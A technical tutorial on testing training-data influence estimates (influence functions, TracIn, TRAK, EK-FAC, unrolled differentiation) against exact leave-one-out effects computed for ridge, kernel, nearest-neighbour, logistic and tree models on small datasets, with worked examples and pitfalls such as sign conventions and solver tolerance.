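# Testing Training-Data Influence Estimates Against Exact Leave-One-Out Effects on Small Datasets

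## Leave-one-out effects and the methods that estimate them

Training data attribution studies how individual training examples affect a machine learning model's behaviour. Its basic quantity is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference in some measurement between a model trained on all the data and the same model retrained with one example removed. Researchers use these effects to find mislabelled examples, debug wrong predictions and decide which data to keep. Retraining once per example takes too much computation for most modern models, so researchers have developed formulas that predict the effect from an already trained model. These predictions are called influence estimates. On a small dataset with a suitable model, researchers can test their accuracy by computing the exact leave-one-out effects and comparing the two.

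### The quantity to predict

Let the training set be $D=\{z_1,\dots,z_n\}$, where each example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ pairs an input with a target. Training selects the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(z_j,\theta),$$

and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ denotes the minimizer of the same sum with $z_i$ left out. The query $z_q$ is the test example at which one compares the two models, and the measured quantity $f(z_q,\theta)$ is a single number that the model yields there. The loss on the query is a common choice. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, work with the logit, the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability, while Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, use the model's prediction itself.

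The size of the effects depends on whether they are measured on the loss or on the correct-class logit. Under the logistic loss, a small change in that logit changes the loss by $1-p$ times as much, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. When $p$ is 0.99, effects on the loss are about a hundred times smaller than effects on the logit.

The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ on the query is

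$$\Delta_i = f(z_q,\hat\theta_{-i})-f(z_q,\hat\theta),$$

the measured quantity without the example minus the same quantity with it. When $f$ is a loss, a positive $\Delta_i$ means that removal hurts, so the example was helping. When $f$ is the correct-class logit the reading flips, because a higher logit is better.

Papers use different sign conventions, and the differences are easy to miss. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, subtract in the order given here, as do Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Park and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, as do Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define influence as the effect of giving an example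 more weight, which makes the score of a helpful example negative, and then multiply by $-1/n$ before comparing it with retraining. Bae and colleagues leave the factor $1/n$ out of their final influence score, which preserves the ranking but makes the magnitudes wrong by a factor of $n$. A sign error turns a rank correlation of 0.9 into −0.9, so anyone who scores several estimators against one set of true effects should first convert them all to a single convention and test the conversion on an example whose effect is obvious.

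### Deriving the influence function

Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, which calculus cannot handle directly. The influence function replaces it with a smooth change in the example's weight. Following Koh and Liang, add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to $z_i$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is the ordinary trained model. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels $z_i$'s share of the average, so the minimizer is exactly $\hat\theta_{-i}$. Both models therefore lie on the same curve, and the only approximation is in estimating the second from the first.

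Because $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is a minimizer, the gradient of its objective is zero there, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term gives the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second gives the example's own gradient, plus a piece multiplied by $\epsilon$ that vanishes. Solving for the rate of movement,

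$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Now extrapolate along this slope to $\epsilon=-1/n$, and use the chain rule to pass from the parameters to the measured quantity:

$$\hat\Delta_i=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(z_q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

A one-parameter model illustrates the error from the extrapolation. If the model predicts a constant, the least-squares fit to the five targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is their mean, 4. Without the 10 it is 2.5, so the true effect of removing that target on the prediction is −1.5. With the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the target 10 is −6, so the influence function predicts −6/5, or −1.2. This estimate has the right sign, but its magnitude is a fifth too small. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true effect.

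The gradient $\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ in the formula is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers tend to get large scores. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, as a measure of the other training points' resistance. Where those points only loosely determine the parameters, a single example can shift the parameters a long way. In their logistic regression separating handwritten 1s from 7s, dropping $H^{-1}$ made every training image with the query's label look helpful, although many of those images were harmful according to the full formula.

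### What the derivation assumes

The average loss must be twice differentiable, and it must have a unique minimum so that $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is a single model. Training must reach that minimum, since the derivation differentiates a condition that holds only there. The Hessian must be invertible. A weight change of $1/n$ must also be small enough for the slope at zero to approximate the curve all the way to $-1/n$. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, run to convergence, meets every condition except possibly the last, which depends on the data.

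Neural networks usually fail the other conditions too. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, a network with more parameters than the data can determine has many equally good minima, so its Hessian can be singular. Training also tends to stop before convergence, where the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. Practitioners commonly replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. They then add damping, a positive constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal, so that $G+\lambda I$ is always invertible. The modified formula gives a number for any network, but it approximates the effect of removing an example under the proximal Bregman response function, not under ordinary retraining. This function gives the parameters that result from removing the example's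 contribution while penalizing changes to the trained model's predictions and parameters.

### From regression diagnostics to machine learning

Statisticians had worked out most of this by the early 1980s. Louis Jaeckel described a closely related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. Frank Hampel's influence function followed in 1974 in robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. In 1977 Dennis Cook proposed measuring how far the coefficients of a linear regression move when one observation is removed. This mattered in practice because a single outlier can pull a least-squares line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed the approach into a set of tools called case-deletion diagnostics.

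Studies of influence from around 1980 used tiny datasets. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters, and say that researchers of that period paid special attention to finding exact solutions or, when that wasn't possible, characterizing the error. Researchers then routinely checked approximations against the effect of actually deleting an observation.

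Koh and Liang brought the method into mainstream machine learning in 2017. The obstacle had been forming and inverting the Hessian, which takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters. They avoided building the matrix by using only Hessian-vector products to solve one linear system per query for $H^{-1}\nabla f$. They then took the dot product of the solution with the gradient of every training example. They also retrained to check the estimates, and for logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

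### Other estimators

Most later estimators keep part of this construction and replace another part. A few also change the quantity they estimate, which matters when comparing their estimates with leave-one-out effects.

**Gradient dot products and TracIn.** The score that takes the least computation is the dot product of the query's gradient with the training example's gradient, which amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) justifies this score separately, by showing that one step of stochastic gradient descent on $z_i$, with learning rate $\eta_t$, lowers the query's loss by roughly $\eta_t\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$. Their method, TracIn, adds up these amounts over every step that used $z_i$. A practical variant, TracInCP, instead evaluates all the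 examples at a few saved checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as a possible source of error. A positive score means that the example reduced the loss, which agrees with the sign of $\Delta_i$. However, TracIn has a different target from leave-one-out, because it divides the whole fall in the query's loss over training among the training examples. If the training set holds two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, yet TracIn can credit both. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage over leave-one-out, but it also means that TracIn scores can match leave-one-out effects poorly even when the implementation is correct.

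**Unrolled differentiation.** Here the target is still the effect of removal, but the derivation treats training as a sequence of updates and never mentions a minimum. Give $z_i$ the weight $1-\epsilon$ in every update, so that $\epsilon=1$ removes it, and let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to $\epsilon$, evaluated at $\epsilon=0$. In the recursion that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, with batches of size $B$ and $H_t$ the Hessian of the current batch's loss,

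$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\mathbb{1}[z_i\in\text{batch}_t]\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

The recursion starts from $r_0=0$. Each appearance of the example adds a term, and the curvature of the loss then changes the terms added earlier. The final $r_T$ estimates how the parameters would have differed if the same run, with the same initial parameters and data order, had left out the example. This does not require convergence or a unique minimum. The usual implementation stores every intermediate set of parameters, which is impractical for large models. Bae and colleagues reduce this storage with SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as statistically constant within each. They needed six checkpoints in their experiments. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation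 as training gets longer, under assumptions that do not include convexity.

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the damped influence-function formula but approximates its matrix. It treats the layers of a network as independent, so that each layer has its own block, and builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a million rows, while the two factors have a thousand each. The eigenvalue correction refits the curvature along each direction that the factors define. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method, and much faster. It measured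 accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining. On a small benchmark, one can invert the matrix directly and so separate the error due to the factoring from the error due to the influence function itself.

**TRAK**, by Park and colleagues, turns a network into something close to a logistic regression. It replaces the network's output with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, so that each example's gradient serves as its input features. It shortens these gradients by random projection, then computes scores with a one-step Newton formula, a standard approximation to leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. Finally, it averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero. The underlying target is the leave-one-out effect on the logit, but Park and colleagues choose the cutoff for small scores using the linear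 datamodeling score, which concerns the removal of many examples at once.

Tong and colleagues analysed TRAK's core approximations separately, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The Newton formula contributes little error, but their bound on the error from linearization is of the same order as the influence itself. Projection to far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters can add substantially more error. They conclude that TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples but still separates very influential examples from weakly influential ones.

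### Why the estimates need an exact check

All of these formulas return a number whether or not their assumptions hold. Koh and Liang computed influence for a linear support vector machine, whose hinge loss has no derivative at one point. They set the derivatives there to zero, and retraining showed that the resulting scores considerably overestimated the effects. When they used a smoothed version of the loss in the influence calculation, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the true changes.

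The user also has to choose the damping parameter $\lambda$, which Hammoudeh and Lowd note is hard to do well because there may be no ground truth to tune it against.

Papers rely heavily on looser checks. One is to judge whether the top-ranked examples resemble the query, but Park and colleagues call such inspection subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having much effect on the model's output for the other. Another popular test is to plant wrong labels in the training data and count how many of them an estimator finds. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Garima and colleagues found more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions restricted to the network's last layer. This is good evidence that TracIn finds bad labels but weak evidence that it predicts the effect of removing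 an example, which it was not designed to do. Bae and colleagues observe more generally that the link between such tasks and counterfactual prediction is often unclear.

The direct check is to remove the example and refit the model, which is practical on small datasets. Computing all the leave-one-out effects for $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs. If one keeps the fitted models, each further query requires only a prediction from each of them. Logistic regression on 200 examples takes 201 short optimizations, while linear regression has a closed formula that gives the effects without refitting. The choice of model matters as much as the size of the dataset. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that when training is deterministic, as in convex optimization, leave-one-out is one of the few influence measures that one can compute exactly in reasonable time. When a network's training outcome depends on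 the random seed, removing an example has no single true effect, and estimating the average effect precisely takes many runs.

Another advantage of small datasets is that each example carries more weight. The effect of removing one is much larger than the optimizer's numerical error, and the linear extrapolation covers a larger change, which makes its error easier to detect. For the mean, the influence function is off by 20 percent with five data points and by 0.002 percent with 50,000.

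## Computing the exact effect of removing one training point

For linear models with squared loss, a single fit is enough to compute every leave-one-out effect. Nearest-neighbour models need only a sorted list of distances. Logistic regression and decision trees require one refit per removed example. In every case, the effect also depends on what one holds fixed during the removal, such as the penalty strength or feature scaling.

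### Least squares and ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the size of the parameters. It minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-x_j^\top\theta)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary least squares. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let $A=X^\top X+\lambda I$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $A\hat\theta=X^\top y$.

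Removing example $i$ subtracts $x_ix_i^\top$ from $A$ and $x_iy_i$ from $X^\top y$. The new parameters therefore satisfy

$$(A-x_ix_i^\top)\,\hat\theta_{-i}=X^\top y-x_iy_i.$$

Subtract $(A-x_ix_i^\top)\hat\theta$ from both sides and write $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$ for the residual. This leaves

$$(A-x_ix_i^\top)(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta)=-x_ir_i.$$

Solving this equation does not require a new matrix inverse. Multiplying $A-x_ix_i^\top$ by the vector $A^{-1}x_i$ gives $(1-h_i)\,x_i$, where $h_i=x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i$. The solution is therefore

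$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=-\frac{A^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is an instance of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) uses the formula in the same way for ridge regression.

The number $h_i$ is the leverage of example $i$. The fitted value $x_i^\top\hat\theta$ is a weighted sum of all the targets, and $h_i$ is the weight on the example's own target. An example whose input lies far from the others has high leverage because few other examples constrain the fit there.

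Statistics texts mostly use leverage for cross-validation, where the query is the removed point itself. For any other query, multiply the parameter change by $x_q$. The leave-one-out effect on the prediction is

$$\Delta_i=-\frac{x_q^\top A^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The influence function gives the same expression without the denominator. For predictions of a linear model, its estimate of the change is the exact change multiplied by $1-h_i$, so it has the right sign but is too small. The error arises because the influence function uses the Hessian of all $n$ examples, although only $n-1$ of them determine the parameters after the removal. In ordinary least squares the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 10 parameters and 200 examples the average leverage is 0.05 and a typical estimate is about 5 percent too small.

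A leverage of exactly 1 means that the other examples cannot determine the parameters uniquely. This happens in least squares when a category appears in only one row, because deleting that row leaves no data to estimate the category's coefficient. The leave-one-out effect then has no unique value for queries in that category. A positive $\lambda$ prevents this by keeping every leverage below 1.

Factoring the matrix takes on the order of $np^2$ operations for $p$ parameters, when $n$ is at least $p$. Computing all $n$ effects for a query then takes about $np$ more. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) recommends computing leverages from a QR or singular value decomposition of $X$, since explicit matrix inverses have numerical drawbacks. It also gives the correction for centring the columns of $X$ and fitting an intercept, which is to add $1/n$ to the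 leverage $h_i$ computed from the centred columns.

### A worked example

For the model $y=\theta x$, with no intercept or penalty, and the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6), we have $A=1+4+9=14$ and $X^\top y=1+4+18=23$, so $\hat\theta=23/14\approx1.643$.

The third point has a fitted value of $69/14$, a residual of $15/14$ and a leverage of $9/14$. The influence-function estimate of the change in $\theta$ from removing it is $-3\times(15/14)/14$, or −0.2296. Dividing by $1-9/14=5/14$ gives the exact change, −0.6429. Refitting without the point gives the same result: the line through the origin that fits (1,1) and (2,2) has slope 1, and $1-23/14=-0.6429$.

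| Removed point | Residual | Leverage | $\theta$ after removal | Exact change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −9/14 | 1/14 | 22/13 | +0.0495 | +0.0459 |
| (2,2) | −18/14 | 4/14 | 19/10 | +0.2571 | +0.1837 |
| (3,6) | 15/14 | 9/14 | 1 | −0.6429 | −0.2296 |

The influence function ranks the three points correctly but underestimates the largest effect by 64 percent, an error that a score based only on ranks would not reflect.

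The errors follow a different pattern when the measured quantity is a loss. For a query with input 1 and target 2, the prediction is $\theta$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(2-\theta)^2$. Removing (3,6) raises this loss by 0.4362, but the influence function predicts an increase of only 0.0820. Removing (2,2) lowers the loss by 0.0588, but the influence function predicts a decrease of 0.0656. The loss curves upward, so a straight line drawn from the trained model lies below it and tends to exaggerate decreases. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, saw a similar pattern when they removed groups of examples from logistic regressions. Influence functions consistently underestimated increases in test loss, but not decreases.

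The true effect on a loss is the difference between the losses of the models trained with and without the point, each computed from that model's exact predictions. Multiplying the exact parameter change by the gradient of the loss would bring back part of the approximation error.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression can fit curves because it replaces the inner product of two inputs with a kernel, a function that measures their similarity. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training examples, $k_q$ the vector of kernel values between the query and those examples, and $G=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The prediction is $f(x_q)=k_q^\top Gy$. The diagonal entries of $KG$ are the leverages.

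Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, prove the closed form without any matrix update. Suppose one trains without example $i$ and then adds it back with a new target, equal to what the model already predicts there. The model fits this target perfectly, so adding the example changes nothing. Removing an example therefore has the same effect as replacing its target with the leave-one-out prediction $f_{-i}(x_i)$. Since the fitted value depends on the example's own target with weight $h_i$,

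$$f_{-i}(x_i)=f(x_i)-h_i\,\big(y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)\big).$$

Rearranging gives $y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)=r_i/(1-h_i)$. This is the amount by which the target has to change, so the effect on any query is

$$\Delta_i=-(k_q^\top G)_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The matrix inverse takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, about a billion for 1,000 examples. Each query adds on the order of $n^2$.

When $\lambda$ is very small, the residual and $1-h_i$ are both close to zero, so dividing one by the other loses precision. The equivalent ratio $(Gy)_i/G_{ii}$ is safer. The two agree because $r_i=\lambda(Gy)_i$ and $1-h_i=\lambda G_{ii}$, a relation that *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) also uses. If $K$ is invertible, the model passes through every training target in the limit $\lambda\to 0$. Every residual is then zero, so the influence function predicts no effect for any example, although the true effects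 are generally not zero.

Bachmann and colleagues apply the closed form to infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like kernel models. For ordinary networks, computing the true effects requires retraining.

### Nearest neighbours

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ training examples closest to the query. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) defines the predicted probability of the query's label as the share of these neighbours that have that label. Removing an example outside the $k$ nearest has no effect. Removing one of the $k$ brings in the next neighbour, so the probability rises by $1/k$, falls by $1/k$ or stays the same. In regression, the prediction is the neighbours' average target, so removing one of them changes the prediction by the new neighbour's target minus the removed one's, divided by $k$.

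Sorting the distances takes $O(n\log n)$ operations per query. If several examples are at the same distance, the tie-breaking rule must not depend on row numbers that shift after a deletion.

*Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) gives a shortcut for the case where the query is the removed example itself. The leave-one-out mean squared error equals the training mean squared error of a model with $k+1$ neighbours, multiplied by $(k+1)^2/k^2$. This factor follows from the leverage formula, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour and has weight $h_i=1/(k+1)$ in its own prediction, so $1/(1-h_i)=(k+1)/k$.

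These models have no parameters to differentiate, so they cannot be used to test gradient-based estimators. Their exact effects are still useful for testing the code that scores estimators, especially how it handles ties, because most of the effects are exactly zero.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has no closed form, so one removes each example in turn and minimizes the objective again. Koh and colleagues write this objective as a sum,

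$$\sum_{j\neq i}\ell(x_j,y_j;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

and keep $\lambda$ the same after the removal. The penalty is necessary for the truth to exist in every case. Without it, a dataset that a plane can separate perfectly has no best finite parameters, and deleting one awkward example can be enough to make a dataset separable.

Newton's method suits small problems. It starts from the parameters trained on all the data. Each step computes the gradient and Hessian of the remaining examples' objective at the current parameters, then moves to the minimum of the quadratic function with those derivatives. The starting point does not affect the solution it converges to, because the penalized objective has only one minimum. With 200 examples, 10 parameters and five steps per refit, computing all the effects takes roughly 20 million operations.

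The first Newton step is an influence estimate, the one-step formula that TRAK uses. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that this step equals the influence function's parameter change multiplied by $1/(1-h_i)$. The leverage is $h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed objective. For a quadratic loss, one step reaches the minimum, which gives another derivation of the ridge regression formula. For the logistic loss, the Hessian changes between steps, so the iteration should continue until convergence to avoid scoring estimators against another estimate.

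### When an iterative fit counts as exact

No iterative solver reaches the minimum exactly, but one can bound the remaining error. Suppose the objective $F$ is strongly convex with constant $\mu$, which means that its curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction. If $\theta^*$ is the minimizer, then

$$\mu\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\nabla F(\theta)^\top(\theta-\theta^*)\le\|\nabla F(\theta)\|\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|,$$

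and so

$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|\le\frac{\|\nabla F(\theta)\|}{\mu}.$$

If the loss is convex, adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes the objective strongly convex with constant at least $\mu$. The error in the parameters is then at most the gradient norm divided by $\mu$. The solver can report the gradient norm, so this bound can be computed without knowing the true minimum.

This error has to be small compared with the leave-one-out effect, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If a logistic regression on 1,000 examples minimizes the average loss plus a penalty with $\mu=0.01$, and the solver stops at a gradient norm of $10^{-4}$, the parameters may be off by 0.01. The logit for a query whose input has length 1 may then be off by the same amount. The effect is the difference between the logits from two fits, so its error may reach 0.02.

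Suppose a training example's input points in the same direction as the query's, both have length 1, and the model assigns the example's label a probability of 0.5. The example's gradient then has length 0.5. If the curvature in that direction is 0.05, removing the example changes the logit by about $0.5/(1000\times0.05)=0.01$. The possible error is twice as large as this effect. To guarantee an error below 1 percent of the effect, the gradient norm must be below $5\times10^{-7}$. With 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 and everything else unchanged, it must be below $5\times10^{-9}$.

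Default settings are often much looser. The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, lists a default tolerance of $10^{-4}$. According to watex's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic*, a copy of the library's code, two of the solvers compare this number with the largest component of the gradient. With 100 parameters, the gradient norm could be ten times as large. It also matters whether the solver minimizes a sum or an average, since the gradient of the sum is $n$ times as large.

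The strength of the penalty matters as much as the tolerance. The penalties in Koh and colleagues' experiments, scaled for the average loss, included $2.2\times10^{-4}$ for a diabetes dataset and $2.2\times10^{-2}$ for images of dogs and fish. At a gradient norm of $10^{-4}$, the bound on the parameter error is 0.45 for the diabetes data and 0.0045 for the images. The actual errors may be much smaller than these worst cases, but there is little reason to rely on that, because a few more Newton steps on a small problem usually bring the gradient norm below $10^{-10}$.

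Starting each refit from the full model can produce false zeros when the tolerance is loose. At that starting point, the gradient of the objective without example $i$ is the example's own gradient divided by $n$, with the opposite sign. In the case above, an example fitted with probability 0.95 has a gradient of length 0.05, which becomes $5\times10^{-5}$ after the division. This is below the tolerance of $10^{-4}$, so the solver stops immediately and the program records an effect of exactly zero.

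Numerical precision also limits how accurately the effect can be computed. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. If removing a point changes a loss of 0.5 by $10^{-5}$, rounding the two losses to 32 bits can cause an error of 0.6 percent in their difference. Double precision removes this problem on small datasets.

### Decision trees with fixed randomness

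A regression tree divides the data by thresholds on the features and predicts the average target within each final group, or leaf. If removing example $i$ doesn't change any thresholds, the prediction in its leaf changes by $-r_i/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of examples in that leaf before the removal, and the predictions in other leaves stay the same. This is the leverage formula with $h_i=1/m$.

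In a decision tree, the training algorithm chooses each split by comparing scores, and removing one example can change which split has the best score. Predictions may then change even for queries that were not in the same leaf as the removed example. Computing the exact effect therefore requires retraining the whole tree.

*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) compared full retraining with LeafRefit on models that add up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. LeafRefit recomputes the leaf values but keeps every split, so, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, it is exact only when the deletion would not have changed the trees' structure. Leave-one-out effects from full retraining had a low correlation with LeafRefit and every other method tested. On average, removing the two examples that full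 retraining ranked highest even raised the test loss less than removing the top one alone. The individual effects were correct, but they reflected structural changes, and they did not sum when both examples were removed. LeafRefit also took longer to set up than retraining from scratch, so on a small dataset the approximation saves no time.

Many tree algorithms also sample rows and features at random. Fixing the random seed may not preserve the sampling, because deleting a row moves every later row up by one, so the same random numbers pick different examples. A better method is to draw each sample once, using permanent example identifiers, and drop only the removed example from it. This gives an exact effect for one fixed set of random choices.

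### Conventions that change the truth

If the objective includes a penalty, the effect of removing a point depends on whether one then divides the summed loss by $n$ or by $n-1$. Suppose the objective is the average loss plus $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Before the removal, multiplying the objective by $n$ gives the summed loss plus a penalty with coefficient $\lambda=n\mu$. After the removal, this coefficient falls to $(n-1)\mu$ if one divides by $n-1$, but stays the same if one keeps dividing by $n$. Without a penalty, the choice makes no difference, because multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not move its minimum.

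In the three-point example with $\mu=1$, $\lambda$ is 3 and $\hat\theta$ is 23/17. Removing (1,1) changes $\hat\theta$ by +0.022 if $\lambda$ stays at 3, and by +0.114, about five times as much, if $\lambda$ falls to 2. Removing (3,6) changes it by −0.728 if $\lambda$ stays at 3 and by −0.639 if $\lambda$ falls to 2.

The discrepancy persists in larger datasets because the extra change, approximately $\mu A^{-1}\hat\theta$, shrinks at the same $1/n$ rate as the effects. To a first approximation, this change is the same for every removed example, so for a single query it adds nearly the same constant to every effect. This often preserves the ranking but can change the signs and magnitudes.

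The influence function derived earlier applies when removing a point leaves the divisor at $n$ and the penalty unchanged. If removing a point also removes its share of the penalty, the influence function has to include the gradient of that share. Either choice can be valid, but the estimate and the exact leave-one-out effect must use the same one.

Published formulas do not always make clear whether the loss is averaged or summed. Bachmann and colleagues define their objective with an average loss, but their proof uses a summed loss with $\lambda$ fixed, and the closed form holds for the summed version. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) shows that its leave-one-out formula matches the least-squares closed form only under the assumption that $n\approx n-1$. With 20 examples, $n$ and $n-1$ differ by 5 percent.

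Some researchers also rescale the effect. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) fits a logistic regression with and without an additional example and multiplies the difference in test error by the size of the training set to offset the $1/n$ shrinkage. It measures the effect of adding an example, so the sign is opposite to the one used here.

Replacing an example with zeros instead of deleting it can also cause disagreement. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does this in its leave-one-out experiment, setting both the input and the output to zero. In a linear regression without an intercept, this is equivalent to deletion, because the point (0,0) contributes nothing to the gradient. With an intercept, the point pulls the line towards the origin. A line with an intercept fitted to the three points above has slope 2.5. Deleting (1,1) raises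 the slope to 4, while replacing it with (0,0) lowers the slope to 1.86, which gives the effect the wrong sign.

Removing a training point can also change how the remaining data are preprocessed. Many pipelines standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 99 values of a feature have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the hundredth value is 10. The standard deviation of all 100 is 1.41. Deleting the outlier and standardizing again makes the remaining values 41 percent larger, which roughly halves the effective penalty on that feature's coefficient. The measured effect then combines the example's contribution to the loss with its contribution to the scaling.

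Choosing the penalty again after each deletion can have an even larger effect. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, found that a single observation can dramatically change the penalty that cross-validation selects for ridge regression. They also note that selecting variables on slightly different versions of a dataset can produce many different models. When a deletion changes the selected features, the effect jumps in a way that an estimator based on derivatives cannot predict. According to *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026), leave-one-out calculations for classifiers based on kernel density estimates are easy if one keeps the original smoothing width but quickly become tiresome if one has to choose it again for every deletion.

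A test of whether an influence function predicts the effect of removing an example from a given model's training objective should keep the scaling, features, penalty and other settings at their full-data values. Learning what would have happened if the example had never been collected requires rerunning the entire pipeline. A benchmark can report both sets of effects, and the difference between them shows how much of an estimator's error comes from preprocessing steps it ignores.

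### Checking the code

The three-point example is a good first test because all its answers are simple fractions. A second test compares the closed form with brute-force refitting on random ridge regression data, using several queries and double precision. On a well-conditioned problem, the two should agree to about ten significant digits. If the refitting uses the same code that will later handle the logistic loss, this test also checks the deletion loop and the solver.

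Another check is to add an example with an extreme input and a weight of zero, then compute the effect of deleting its row. The effect should be zero up to numerical error. If it is not, some step still depends on the row, perhaps because the code standardizes the features without using the weights or divides the loss by the number of rows.

In ridge regression, one can also test the code by adding an example with full weight whose target equals the model's current prediction for it. Its residual is zero, so adding it leaves the parameters unchanged if the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ stays fixed relative to the summed loss, and removing it should then have no effect. A nonzero effect usually means that the code is rescaling the penalty.

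For iterative fits, one can check the numerical error by repeating the calculation with a tolerance 100 times smaller and comparing how much the effects change with the differences between the effects one wants to rank. An error of $10^{-6}$ is harmless when the effects are around $10^{-3}$ but not when they are around $10^{-6}$. Repeating a few of the refits from a different starting point gives additional evidence of convergence.

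Another test distinguishes a coding mistake in the influence function from extrapolation error. It reduces an example's weight by 1 percent instead of removing the example, refits the model, and multiplies the resulting change by 100. For (3,6) in the three-point example, this gives −0.2311, which is close to the influence estimate of −0.2296 and far from the full effect of −0.6429. If the scaled result and the estimate are not close, the code for one of them is probably wrong. If they are close but full removal gives a different result, the difference comes from the linear extrapolation.

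## Building a small benchmark dataset

A benchmark for influence estimates needs a training set, a model with fixed training settings, a list of points to delete, and a set of queries with a quantity to measure on each. These choices can change an estimator's score by more than switching to another estimator. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) fitted linear regressions to 100 synthetic points with 10 features and varied only the noise in the training and query targets. It evaluated estimators by the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between an estimator's summed scores for random training subsets and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets. The influence function's score ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 across noise settings, while TracIn scored at most about 0.04 lower within each setting.

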